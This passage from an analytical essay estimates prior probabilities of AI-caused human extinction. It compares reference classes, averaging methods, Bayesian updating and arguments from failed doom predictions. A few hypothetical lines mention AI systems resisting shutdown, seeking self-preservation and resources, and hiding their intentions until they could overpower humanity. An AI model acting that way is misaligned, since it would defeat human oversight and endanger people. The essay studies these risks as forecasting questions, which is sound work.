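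Each mean is sensitive to a different kind of error. If the smallest probability were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would stay at 3.4%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.02%. If the largest were 20% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean would double to 6.7%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.14%.

The forecaster uses odds because geometric means of raw probabilities can be inconsistent. *Aggregating forecasts*, a contribution to an online discussion, gives an example in which Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 99%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain. The geometric means of the raw probabilities are 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which do not add up to 100%. For very small probabilities, the two methods give nearly the same result.

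People disagree about which mean to use even in simple cases. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a forecaster has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the geometric method as a popular answer to this problem but argues for the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. The case for the geometric mean is stronger if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, because it prevents a careless guess of 10% from dominating a careful guess of 1 in a million.

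A reference class is different, because its members are separate risks and not rival guesses about one risk. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers have a 1% chance of crashing this year and the other half have an 11% chance. If the insurer knows nothing else about a new customer, it should use the arithmetic mean, 6%, because that is the share of such customers who will crash. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.4%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would lose money. A forecaster who treats AI as a typical member of the class of candidate risks is in the same position, so the arithmetic mean is the right one for a prior.

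The forecaster can still use the geometric mean of odds to pool several estimates of the same risk, such as those for asteroids, before taking the arithmetic mean across the different risks. The arithmetic mean will still be sensitive to its largest entry, and the remedy is to examine that entry closely, as with bioterrorism. Switching to the geometric mean would only hide that problem and add another, sensitivity to the smallest entry.

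Freitas-Groff lists the chance that the vacuum of space collapses, one of the 16 entries, as at most 1 in 10^660 a year. If he had included that figure as it stands and weighted all the entries equally, the geometric mean would have been about 1 in 10^48 a year. His summary records the smallest entry as zero, and he avoids the problem by winsorising, which means replacing a zero with the next smallest value in the set. This is sensible, but it shows that the geometric mean of this class depends on how the compiler handles a risk too small to worry about.

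### Checking the units

Some of the figures presented as yearly appear to be chances per century. Freitas-Groff gives the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km wide as 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and 1 in 150 million in the present one, citing Ord's *The Precipice* for both. Newberry takes the same two numbers from the book but describes them as chances per century. *Asteroid spotting* (Works in Progress, 2021) also gives 1 in 150 million as Ord's estimate for the next 100 years.

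The entries for exploding stars have the same problem. *Summary of The Precipice*, an online digest of the book, gives 1 in 5 million for a supernova that would destroy 30% of the ozone layer and 1 in 2.5 million for a gamma-ray burst. It states no period beside either number, but the surrounding discussion is about risk per century. Freitas-Groff lists both numbers as yearly chances, along with a supernova figure of 1 in 50 million for this century.

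The Earth's history suggests that the 1 in 1.5 million chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid is per century rather than per year. If it were per year, about 44 of them should have hit the Earth since the one that killed the dinosaurs. A chance of 1 in 1.5 million per century means one impact every 150 million years, which is close to the estimate in Mehta and Stahl (2022), *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, that an asteroid of that kind hits about once every hundred million years. Works in Progress states that 10 km asteroids arrive once every million years, but this seems to be a separate error, because the formula it quotes gives about once every 120 million years.

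CERN Courier's *Gamma-ray bursts are a real threat to life* (2015) reports a study that found a 50% chance that at least one burst in the past 500 million years was close enough to cause a major extinction. A rate of 1 in 2.5 million per year would mean about 200 such bursts in that time, and 1 in 2.5 million per century would mean about two. The per-century reading is closer to the study's result, and it also agrees with ÓhÉigeartaigh's figure of one threatening stellar explosion every 250 to 500 million years.

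A separate table in the same survey supports the same conclusion. Freitas-Groff gives the yearly rate of mass extinctions from all causes as 1 in 100 million, which matches the record of five in roughly 500 million years. His yearly figure for large asteroids is 67 times higher, even though the all-cause rate already includes mass extinctions caused by asteroids.

He almost certainly copied five figures per century into a yearly table, which made them a hundred times too high. Correcting them makes little difference to the prior. If all the entries have equal weight, the arithmetic mean falls by about 7%, which lowers the prior from 0.0054% to about 0.005%. The change is small because bioterrorism and the other large entries dominate the mean. The maximum is still 0.056%. The geometric mean falls by a factor of about four, because it is sensitive to a hundredfold error even in a small entry.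 Ranking the individual risks requires the corrected figures. In the uncorrected table, a large asteroid in an average century looks more dangerous than nuclear war, but after the correction nuclear war is about 75 times as dangerous as the asteroid.

### Counting inventions that might have ended humanity

For his other prior, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out every one he could imagine threatening something like extinction. His ten-year calculations imply about 10 categories of such inventions, or 91 counted individually, none of which caused human extinction.

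The base rate is therefore zero, but the next threatening invention is not certain to be safe, because ten cases would usually all be harmless even if the true rate were 1 in 100. The usual solution is to start with a probability distribution over the unknown rate and update it using the ten cases. Freitas-Groff starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing else is assumed.

The Jeffreys prior belongs to a family called beta distributions. In the distribution Beta(a, b), the density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the mean is a/(a + b). The Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), so its mean is one half. If the true rate is p, and the inventions are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out harmless is (1−p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior density by this chance. The product is proportional to p^(−0.5) × (1−p)^(n−0.5),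 which is the density of Beta(0.5, n + 0.5). Its mean is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n).

With 10 categories, this gives 1/22, or 4.5%. With 91 inventions, it gives 1/184, or 0.5%.

Laplace's rule of succession, an older method, starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between zero and one as equally likely. The same steps give Beta(1, n + 1), which has a mean of 1/(n + 2). The mean is 8.3% for 10 categories and 1.1% for 91 inventions, almost twice the Jeffreys results.

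Freitas-Groff also calculates an upper bound that needs no prior. It is the rate p at which n inventions would have only a 1% chance of all being harmless. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.01 gives p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n). He calls this the 99th percentile, but it is a confidence bound rather than a percentile of the distribution he derived from the Jeffreys prior. With 10 categories, the bound is 37%, whereas the 99th percentile of that distribution is about 28%.

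| Harmless cases | Jeffreys prior, 1/(2 + 2n) | Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2) | Upper bound, 1 − 0.01^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 37% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

These are the figures for extinction within ten years of an invention. The fifty-year figures are slightly higher, at 5.0% and 0.6%, and imply about 9 categories and 81 inventions. These counts are presumably lower because fewer inventions have been around for fifty years. Freitas-Groff adds a third count based on present-day technologies. He estimated the share of emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction, and used it to work out that he would once have found about 7 past technologies threatening, which gives a probability of 6.3%. The weighted arithmetic mean of the three fifty-year figures is 3.9%.

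When a record contains no extinctions, the estimate depends only on the prior and the length of the list, n. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50%, which the forecaster divides by n + 1. Hardly anyone would defend 50% as the chance that a newly threatening invention will kill everyone. The same prior also gives a 20% chance that more than nine in ten such inventions cause extinction. If another forecaster starts with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and gives it the same weight, using Beta(0.001, 0.999), ten harmless categories bring the estimate down to 1 in 11,000. The Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 22 from the same record, which is 500 times higher.

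The length of the list depends on how the compiler divides it, as with biotechnology. Grouping the 91 inventions into 10 categories raises the estimate more than eightfold without any new evidence. The formula treats the cases as independent trials, which is a reason to group inventions that share dangers. AI as a whole is also more like a category than a single invention, so 4.5% is a more natural estimate than 0.5% for someone who accepts the Jeffreys prior.

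The choice of prior matters less when the record contains some hits. If 10 inventions out of 50 had produced the outcome, the Jeffreys prior would give 20.6% and Laplace's rule 21.2%. Freitas-Groff uses the same method to estimate how often a potentially transformative invention actually transforms the world. Some have, and he finds the resulting fifty-year figure of 17.8% fairly informative. He suggests treating the extinction figures as upper bounds, because they leave out other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

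### Why the two results differ

The fifty-year arithmetic mean is 0.0054% for known extinction risks and 3.9% for threatening inventions, which is about 700 times higher. Yet both supposedly estimate how dangerous something is likely to be if people have reason to fear that it could end humanity.

The averaged estimates include what researchers have learned about each threat. Astronomers know how often large asteroids arrive, so they can put the probability far lower than a count of harmless cases could justify. The count starts from even odds and uses only the fact that humanity is still here. To get 0.0054% from the Jeffreys formula, Freitas-Groff would have needed about 9,300 threatening inventions, all of them harmless. No plausible list is that long, so even a list of entirely harmless inventions would have given a much higher number.

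The two figures also measure different kinds of exposure. The count covers what happens once a threatening invention exists. The average mostly measures how likely a disaster is to begin in the next fifty years and then kill everyone, and large asteroids or supernovae will probably not arrive in that time. Freitas-Groff recognises this and also estimates the risk per occurrence of a threatening event, which he considers more suitable if most of the danger from AI comes soon after its arrival. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 0.12%, which would narrow the gap to about 30-fold. But there are only four of them, and more than 80% of their total comes from the share of dangerous asteroids that are over 10 km wide. That share does not directly measure how often an impact would kill everyone.

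Which figure to trust more depends on whether the threats researchers have quantified are typical of those they haven't. If researchers had picked candidate risks at random, investigated them thoroughly and found an average extinction risk of 0.005%, that would be a fair prior for the next risk, however frightening it looked beforehand. But the quantified risks are not a random sample, because threats that leave a physical record are easier to quantify. If the risks that are hard to measure are also more dangerous, the average will be too low for AI.

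This is a good reason to doubt the lower figure, but it does not support 3.9%, most of which comes from starting at 50%. When Freitas-Groff combines his reference classes, he gives much more weight to the known extinction risks than to the inventions. That seems right, as long as nobody treats 0.005% as a measurement. A cautious forecaster could reasonably start anywhere between the two figures, and should explain why they chose that starting point.

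### Updating the prior

A prior is only a starting point, and Freitas-Groff recommends using odds to adjust it for specific arguments. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely a piece of evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. Multiplying the prior odds by this number, the likelihood ratio, gives the posterior odds.

Suppose researchers test advanced AI systems and find that the systems try to avoid being switched off. A forecaster judges that the tests would show this in 80% of cases where AI goes on to cause extinction and in 8% of cases where it does not. The likelihood ratio is 80/8, or 10. A prior of 3.9% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 24. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 24, or a posterior of about 29%. If the prior is instead 0.0054%, or odds of about 1 to 18,500, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,850, or a posterior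 of 0.054%.

The multiplication has to use odds because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. With a likelihood ratio of 30, multiplying the 3.9% probability directly would give 117%, while using odds gives a probability of about 55%.

Updating on the same evidence doesn't change the ratio between the odds of the two priors. To reach a posterior of 10%, someone who starts at 3.9% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, while someone who starts at 0.0054% needs a ratio of about 2,000. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence about AI and still reach very different probabilities, because one started with a list of inventions and the other with a list of known hazards.

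The forecaster must also avoid counting evidence twice. AI is on the list of candidate risks because serious people have argued that it could end humanity, so the prior already accounts for the existence of those arguments. The forecaster can still update on the arguments if they are stronger than those usually made for other candidate risks. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from separate tests can also count evidence twice. Two results with likelihood ratios of 10 justify a combined ratio of 100 only if each would be just as informative once the other was known. For two tests of the same AI system for the same behaviour, the combined ratio will usually be well below 100.

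## Arguing from predictions of doom that did not come true

Freitas-Groff's count of harmless inventions puts numbers on an argument that people usually make without any. The argument is that earlier generations expected one technology or trend after another to ruin the world, and the world is still here, so the prediction about AI will probably fail too. Careful advocates add that people spread stories of doom whether or not there is a danger, so we can learn little about AI from the present fear of it.

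### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made this argument. In a public debate in 2023 he recalled that Socrates opposed writing and the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and he mentioned a website that collects newspaper clippings of mistaken fears about technology. According to the blogger algon33, LeCun has also compared fears of AI doom with fears about coffee. He told Fortune (2026) that there is "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one", although he was talking about jobs.

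LeCun uses the printing press for another purpose in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He accepts that the press helped people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but thinks its benefits were well worth the harm. This reasoning only works if society survives to enjoy the benefits, so it cannot settle whether AI might end humanity.

*AI #45*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, reproduces much of a post about coffee by the technology writer Daniel Jeffries. The post, which had over 800,000 views, described how rulers taxed coffee houses, shut them down and arrested their owners. Jeffries expected the fear of AI to fade as the fear of coffee had, and that in ten years children would wonder what the fuss was about. Komninou (2026) makes a milder version of the argument in *We've Been Here Before*, which begins with Socrates's warning that writing would weaken memory. Komninou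 grants that he was partly right, since people now rely on written records instead of memory.

Ben Landau-Taylor gives a much fuller version in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, or even after trains and electric light had changed city life. The fear appeared after the First World War, when writers and politicians expected the next war to finish Europe. Since 1945, he argues, the public has feared nuclear explosions, then fallout, then nuclear winter, as well as overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Each time, experts described an extreme but conceivable case, and some sketched how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists then dropped the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years most people lost interest, often though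 nobody had refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor does not conclude that AI is safe. He concedes that each prediction must be judged on its technical merits, and that humanity is surely closer to destroying itself with technology than it was in 1918. His history also counts against looser versions of the argument, such as the investor Sarah Guo's claim that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. A writer on an online forum searched for credible predictions of that kind and found none. People did fear lesser harms from these technologies. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after a lineman died on them in 1889.

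A failed prediction of doom can still contain a useful warning. Landau-Taylor quotes Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers burned large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the war killed about 7% of Europe's population. Someone who dismissed Baldwin's warning because earlier predictions of doom had failed would have badly underestimated the danger of bombing.

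### What a failed prediction can show

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out what people mean when they answer worries about AI by citing a past false alarm about coffee. Taken literally, the argument fails because one false alarm does not show that the next alarm is false. He therefore looked for a more charitable reading.

People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they tell the same kind of story about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that predictions of doom have a terrible record, because the world has never ended. Alexander answers that many failed predictions were about mass death rather than the death of everyone, and mass death has sometimes happened, as in the Second World War. This reading also doesn't explain the coffee story, since the rulers who feared coffee were worried about revolution.

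The coffee story could also serve as an existence proof, showing that worried people can be wrong. Alexander noticed that people on his own side argue this way too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked this example as a warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible, but it has the same form as the coffee story. Both examples refute only people who claim complete certainty, and few people do.

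Perhaps the speaker wants to remind listeners of other panics, such as the one over violent video games. But other stories remind them of dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed a great many people. To use the reminder fairly, the speaker would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

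The coffee story could also be one small piece of evidence among many. Its value depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker picked a past fear at random and it turned out to be groundless, that is slight evidence that fears are usually groundless. But if the speaker went looking for a groundless fear, finding one is almost no evidence, because everyone already knew there were some. Alexander ended by admitting that he still did not understand the argument.

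The best replies to him treat the argument as a claim about the people who raise alarms. One reader suggested that it expresses a lesson many people learn from experience, that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them gains from your fear. Another reader discussed the old complaint that young people are getting worse. If every generation of adults makes this complaint regardless of what the young are like, hearing it again is no evidence about the young.

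Likelihood ratios show how strong this reply is. Suppose the public is alarmed by 90% of the inventions that really could end humanity. If it is also alarmed by 10% of harmless inventions, its alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 9. If it is alarmed by 60% of harmless inventions, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A long, fairly collected list of false alarms would support the 60% figure and give us a good reason to discount public fear of AI. But public alarm still would not lower the odds of danger unless people fear harmless inventions more often than dangerous ones. The list also would not affect evidence that does not depend on the public mood, such as tests of AI systems.

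Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, made a related point in a reply to Jeffries, quoted in *AI #45*. If a parent asks whether a new bridge is safe for children, the builder should show the calculations rather than say that people once feared coffee. People who predict disaster should argue their case just as fully, and Landau-Taylor's main complaint in Palladium is that they skip critical steps.

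In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins compare accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom and suggest that fears of AI may be misplaced. Comparing both kinds is a better method than telling a single story. However, they also stress the importance of actionable solutions in legitimate concerns. Having a solution is a poor test of whether a danger is real, because an asteroid that nobody could deflect would still kill people.

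### Checking a list of examples

The table takes six examples that people often put on such lists and sets out what each prediction actually was.

| Example | Did anyone predict extinction? | Who gave the warning, and why | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | No, sedition and moral decline | Rulers and clerics, who saw what went on in coffee houses | Coffee spread, and England had a revolution in 1688 |
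| Population bomb | Mainly famine and social collapse in the 1970s | The zoologist Paul Ehrlich, from population growth | The date passed, and food supplies outgrew the population |
| Y2K | Mainly failures of computers and infrastructure | Programmers, from a known fault in software | The date passed after years of repairs |
| Grey goo | Yes | The engineer Eric Drexler, from a theoretical argument | Nobody has built the machines |
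| Particle colliders | Yes | A few critics, from speculative physics | The colliders ran for years without harm |
| Nuclear war | Sometimes | Physicists and climate modellers, from fallout and smoke | No full-scale nuclear war has happened, but one still could |

Grey goo is Drexler's name for tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all living things. He described the danger in 1986, and later argued that manufacturing on that scale would not need machines able to copy themselves in the wild. Nobody has tested the prediction, because the machines do not exist. The prediction about nuclear war is also conditional. Szilard warned in 1950 that cobalt bombs could spread deadly fallout over the whole Earth, but nobody built any, so people's survival does not refute his argument. Landau-Taylor objects to it on technical grounds, doubting that the fallout could have covered the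 globe.

Fears about particle colliders come closest to the kind of example this argument requires. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) describes how concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York led to a detailed technical report on three scenarios. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, a particle of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more strange matter, or a change in the vacuum of space that spread at the speed of light. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider over similar fears. Specialists judged the machines safe, partly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Both colliders then ran without causing a catastrophe.

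If the only test is whether civilisation survived, all six predictions count as failures. Counting only predictions of extinction removes coffee, the population bomb and Y2K. If the event that was supposed to kill everyone must also have happened, grey goo and nuclear war drop out, leaving only the colliders. If most specialists must also have thought the danger serious, no cases remain. The Jeffreys formula puts the chance that the next such prediction comes true at 7% after six failures and 25% after one, even though the evidence about AI itself is the same in both cases.

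Other rules make the list longer. Including religious prophecies of the end of the world adds many failures, and including warnings of lesser harm adds those about tobacco and leaded petrol, which were correct. The two best-known failed predictions with dates in the table, Ehrlich's famines and Y2K, also concerned lesser harm, so they are weak evidence about extinction. Specialists had already rejected the clearest failed prediction of extinction, which concerned the colliders, whereas many leading AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously.

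Some people argue more narrowly that those who worry about AI have already predicted disasters that never came. A common example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of its language model GPT-2, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass humans within 5 to 20 years, so events can't prove him wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky declines to give dates. Landau-Taylor objects that careful experts hedge so much that events never prove them wrong. He has a point, since a forecast without a date can't be credited as accurate, but it can't be counted as a failed prediction either.

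### Dangers that people averted

A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers spent years repairing important systems, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Sceptics reply that countries which did much less also had few problems, so the danger must have been smaller than the warnings implied. But those countries may have relied less on computers, and much of their software came from places where programmers had already repaired it. We don't know what would have happened without the repairs, so we cannot tell how much they helped.

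Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famines that high-yield crops helped to prevent. The danger therefore did not pass by itself, but Ehrlich's warning deserves little credit, because plant breeders had begun developing those crops long before the book appeared.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to the failed-predictions argument, includes a passage in which Will Petillo considers only warnings that many relevant experts supported. He thinks the fear of a population crisis was false, but that the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war were real threats that people averted or reduced. He concludes that we should assume by default that the danger from AI is real and will pass only if people act.

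Petillo says he compiled his list of four from memory, and it is too short to support a default. His best example is the ozone hole. Scientists measured the loss of ozone and identified the chemicals that caused it, and the layer began to recover after governments restricted them. This shows that the harm was real and that people reduced it, but not that humanity would otherwise have died out. The same doubt applies to nuclear war, which ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks is unlikely to kill everyone directly. Petillo's examples still weaken the usual argument. If humanity survived earlier dangers because people heeded warnings, its survival is a reason for confidence about AI only if people also heed warnings about AI.

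### How people choose the examples

If 300 of 1,000 past warnings about new technologies had been correct, someone who enjoys amusing mistakes could pick 50 of the other 700 and have a list with no correct warnings. The list could be the same if 900 had been correct.

Correct warnings make less interesting stories, and people often stop using a technology that proves dangerous. Shops no longer sell Radithor, a drink that contained radium, and airships no longer carry passengers across the Atlantic. In another reply collected in *AI #45*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias pointed out that the coffee story could equally have been used against people who worried about crack cocaine in the 1980s or the mass marketing of oxycodone.

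In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), algon33 goes further and argues that even the usual examples were often correct warnings of lesser harm. Machines put textile workers out of work, books made people worse at reciting long poems from memory, and coffee houses helped people organise against their rulers. Charles II tried to ban coffee houses in England in 1675, and the AI researcher Davidad (also quoted in *AI #45*) thinks the king was right to fear them. According to Davidad, the Dutch used the flow of information through coffee houses to persuade English lords to invite the invasion of 1688, which overthrew Charles's brother, James II.

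A reader objected that algon33 was cherry-picking too. Christians have wrongly predicted the Rapture dozens of times, and legalising gay marriage did not lead to the legalisation of bestiality, as some opponents had said it would. The reader added that sceptics claim people are biased towards apocalyptic thinking, not that technology never does harm, and that only an unbiased sample could test for this bias. That seems right. The essay gives each example only a sentence or two, and it counts vague warnings as correct even where the predicted ruin never followed. It refutes the claim that warnings about technology are always wrong, but its examples of lost skills and trades have little bearing on extinction.

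No systematic dataset of past predictions of technological doom seems to exist. One forum author asked several people working on AI safety for one and found none. The author thought it worth paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile it. It would record whether the people building each technology shared the fear, and whether their arguments could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The researchers would also have to choose the warnings before checking how they turned out, for instance by taking every warning that certain newspapers and scientific journals printed in certain years.

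### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

Like the list of candidate risks, even a perfect archive of past predictions could never contain a human extinction. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examined a more general form of this problem in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), using a simple model. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe strikes with probability P during some period, and that if it strikes, the chance that observers still exist afterwards is Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that observers find such a catastrophe in their past is

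PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Observers who took their own history as a fair sample would estimate the danger at about 9% when it was 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković calls this factor the anthropic overconfidence parameter. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone's history would survive the catastrophe, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

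In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow". They argued that the geological record may understate the danger from large asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, particularly for severe events in the recent past, because those would have been the most likely to prevent humans from existing today. On this view, humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that it is safe.

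The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that we could never discover an extinction in our own past, but denies that this biases the historical record as survivorship bias would. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might agree. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival may be evidence that the dangers were small, even though nobody could have observed our extinction.

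The disagreement makes a large difference to the failed-predictions argument. Suppose ten independent predictions of extinction have reached their dates, and such predictions come true either 1% or 30% of the time. The chance of surviving all ten is 90% at the lower rate and about 3% at the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by 32 to 1 if it counts as ordinary evidence, but favours neither rate if survivors must ignore it. Thomas's side is more convincing for predictions within living memory. People who heard a warning in 1960 already existed before the predicted danger, and could reasonably become less worried as the years passed. But few predictions of extinction have reached a date or a test, so there is much less of this evidence than readers of the popular lists would think.

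Forecasters can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that would look different if the danger were high. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom does this for cosmic disasters. If such disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's fairly late formation to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. Cosmic rays cause the same kinds of collision as particle colliders, so the result is also reassuring about colliders. It does not help with AI, because AI has no natural counterpart.

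For man-made dangers, the nearest equivalent is the record of disasters that left survivors. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth or a third of the world's population, and none has done so since 1945. This is real evidence against the most pessimistic view of technology in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, with the argument that the most destructive thing people can do has grown from swords to nuclear arsenals, so a safe record with weaker technologies is a poor guide to stronger ones. Also, if an AI system hid its intentions until it could defeat everyone at once, as some researchers fear, there might be no smaller disasters beforehand.

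## Choosing among rival reference classes for AI

AI is a candidate risk, a commercial product, and a technology with a record of accidents. If it comes to outperform people at most tasks, it will also resemble a newly arrived species that is more capable than the existing ones. Each description suggests a different set of past cases, and the forecaster's choice of set can change the starting probability of extinction more than a thousandfold.

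### The arrival of a more capable species

Bostrom has compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff used this analogy to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would drive humans extinct, setting it equal to the share of other species that died out after a much more capable one appeared. He thinks this is a fair test because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. One is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. If that is true of AI, it should also be true of clever animals.

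The calculation starts with megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. About half of megafauna species died out shortly after humans reached them, although "shortly" covers a period from roughly 38,000 to 2,000 BCE. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, and people today are in the position a typical large animal was in then, the chance of human extinction is 50%.

But humans are not the only intelligent animals. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven anything to extinction. If AI is like a great ape picked at random, the expected share is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If it is like a primate picked at random, he divides by 450 species and gets 0.11%. He also counts by genus, a group of related species, dividing by four for great apes and 72 for primates. The table shows his four main measures.

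| What died out, or may do so | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The columns use the same facts about extinct animals and differ only in which animals count as intelligent newcomers. In most rows, that choice changes the estimate by a factor of 450. Freitas-Groff averages figures from all three columns with a few for invasive mammals. If all the entries had equal weight, the four in the "humans alone" column would supply 82% of the total, so the average mainly reflects how much weight he gives to the human case.

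He quotes Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long report on power-seeking AI, as remarking that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees. The remark bears on the choice of column because being somewhat cleverer than other species evidently does not bring control over them, and humans may have crossed a threshold that other apes did not. If AI crossed a similar threshold relative to humans, the average great ape would be a poor guide to it. The forecaster would then have to use humans alone, and could not establish a rate from that single case.

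Freitas-Groff also had to account for speed. At the pace of a biological species, an AI would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. But if the pace depends on how much computation the AI performs, it could go through the equivalent of all human history in that time. He gives weight to both possibilities. His summary gives a fifty-year arithmetic mean of 6.7%, with individual estimates from 0 to 67%, while a more detailed part of the same document gives a mean of 8.2%.

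### Defective products, AI accidents and mass deaths

A forecaster who sees AI as one more product can ask how often products have serious defects. Freitas-Groff collected American figures for cars, drugs and meat. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill someone. Safety problems cause 1.35% of new drugs to leave the market. The arithmetic mean of all his entries is 2.3%. The lowest, about 2 in 10 billion, is the share of meat recalled multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance that recalled meat kills the person who eats it.

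He points out that recalls become more common as a society takes safety more seriously, so a careful country can appear to make worse products. A recall also requires that the manufacturer can still take the product back, which nobody can do in the AI failure that people fear most.

For accidents involving AI itself, Freitas-Groff used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, which around 2023 contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people. He fitted twelve statistical curves to the numbers of people harmed and extended each to 8 billion deaths. Nine gave a probability of zero, and the other three, all power laws, gave between 0.002% and 0.01% a year. The average of the twelve is 0.072% over fifty years. The power laws account for all of this average, which would have been four times as high if he had used them alone. None of the curves passed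 a test of fit, and he advises great scepticism about the results. He also expects future systems to be more powerful, and therefore more dangerous, than those in the database.

One AI researcher used a broader reference class, past events that killed a large share of humanity from any cause. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives about a 2% chance of such an event each year. All eleven were wars, famines or epidemics. For events that kill at least 10%, the chance is about 0.2% a year, or 9.5% over the next fifty years if the rate stays constant. An event of that size would meet the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe but would not necessarily be existential. Events in this reference class have been rarer since about 1960, so counting only from then gives a lower rate.

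In this record, an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. Nothing in the record supports extending this pattern to extinction. An epidemic that has killed most of its hosts spreads less easily to the rest, and a famine eases when there are fewer people to feed. If the pattern did hold, extinction would have a probability of 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years. That is about 185 times Freitas-Groff's average for known extinction risks.

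| Reference class | What the forecaster assumes about AI | Result over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | It affects humans as intelligent newcomers affected other species | 6.7% chance of extinction |
| Product defects | It fails as often as cars, drugs and meat, and the failure is fatal to everyone | 2.3% chance of extinction |
| AI incidents so far | Its future accidents follow the same distribution as past ones | 0.072% chance of extinction |
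| Mass deaths since 1500 | It leaves the historical rate unchanged | 9.5% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity |

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction risks, and far less to everything else. He discounts the AI incidents because there are so few, and the product defects because it is hard to say which defect would correspond to a catastrophe. The count of threatening inventions depends too heavily on its starting assumption. The species class is the only one he has no strong reason to think overestimates or underestimates extinction risk. AI might be more dangerous than a new species because it could improve itself, or safer because people design it.

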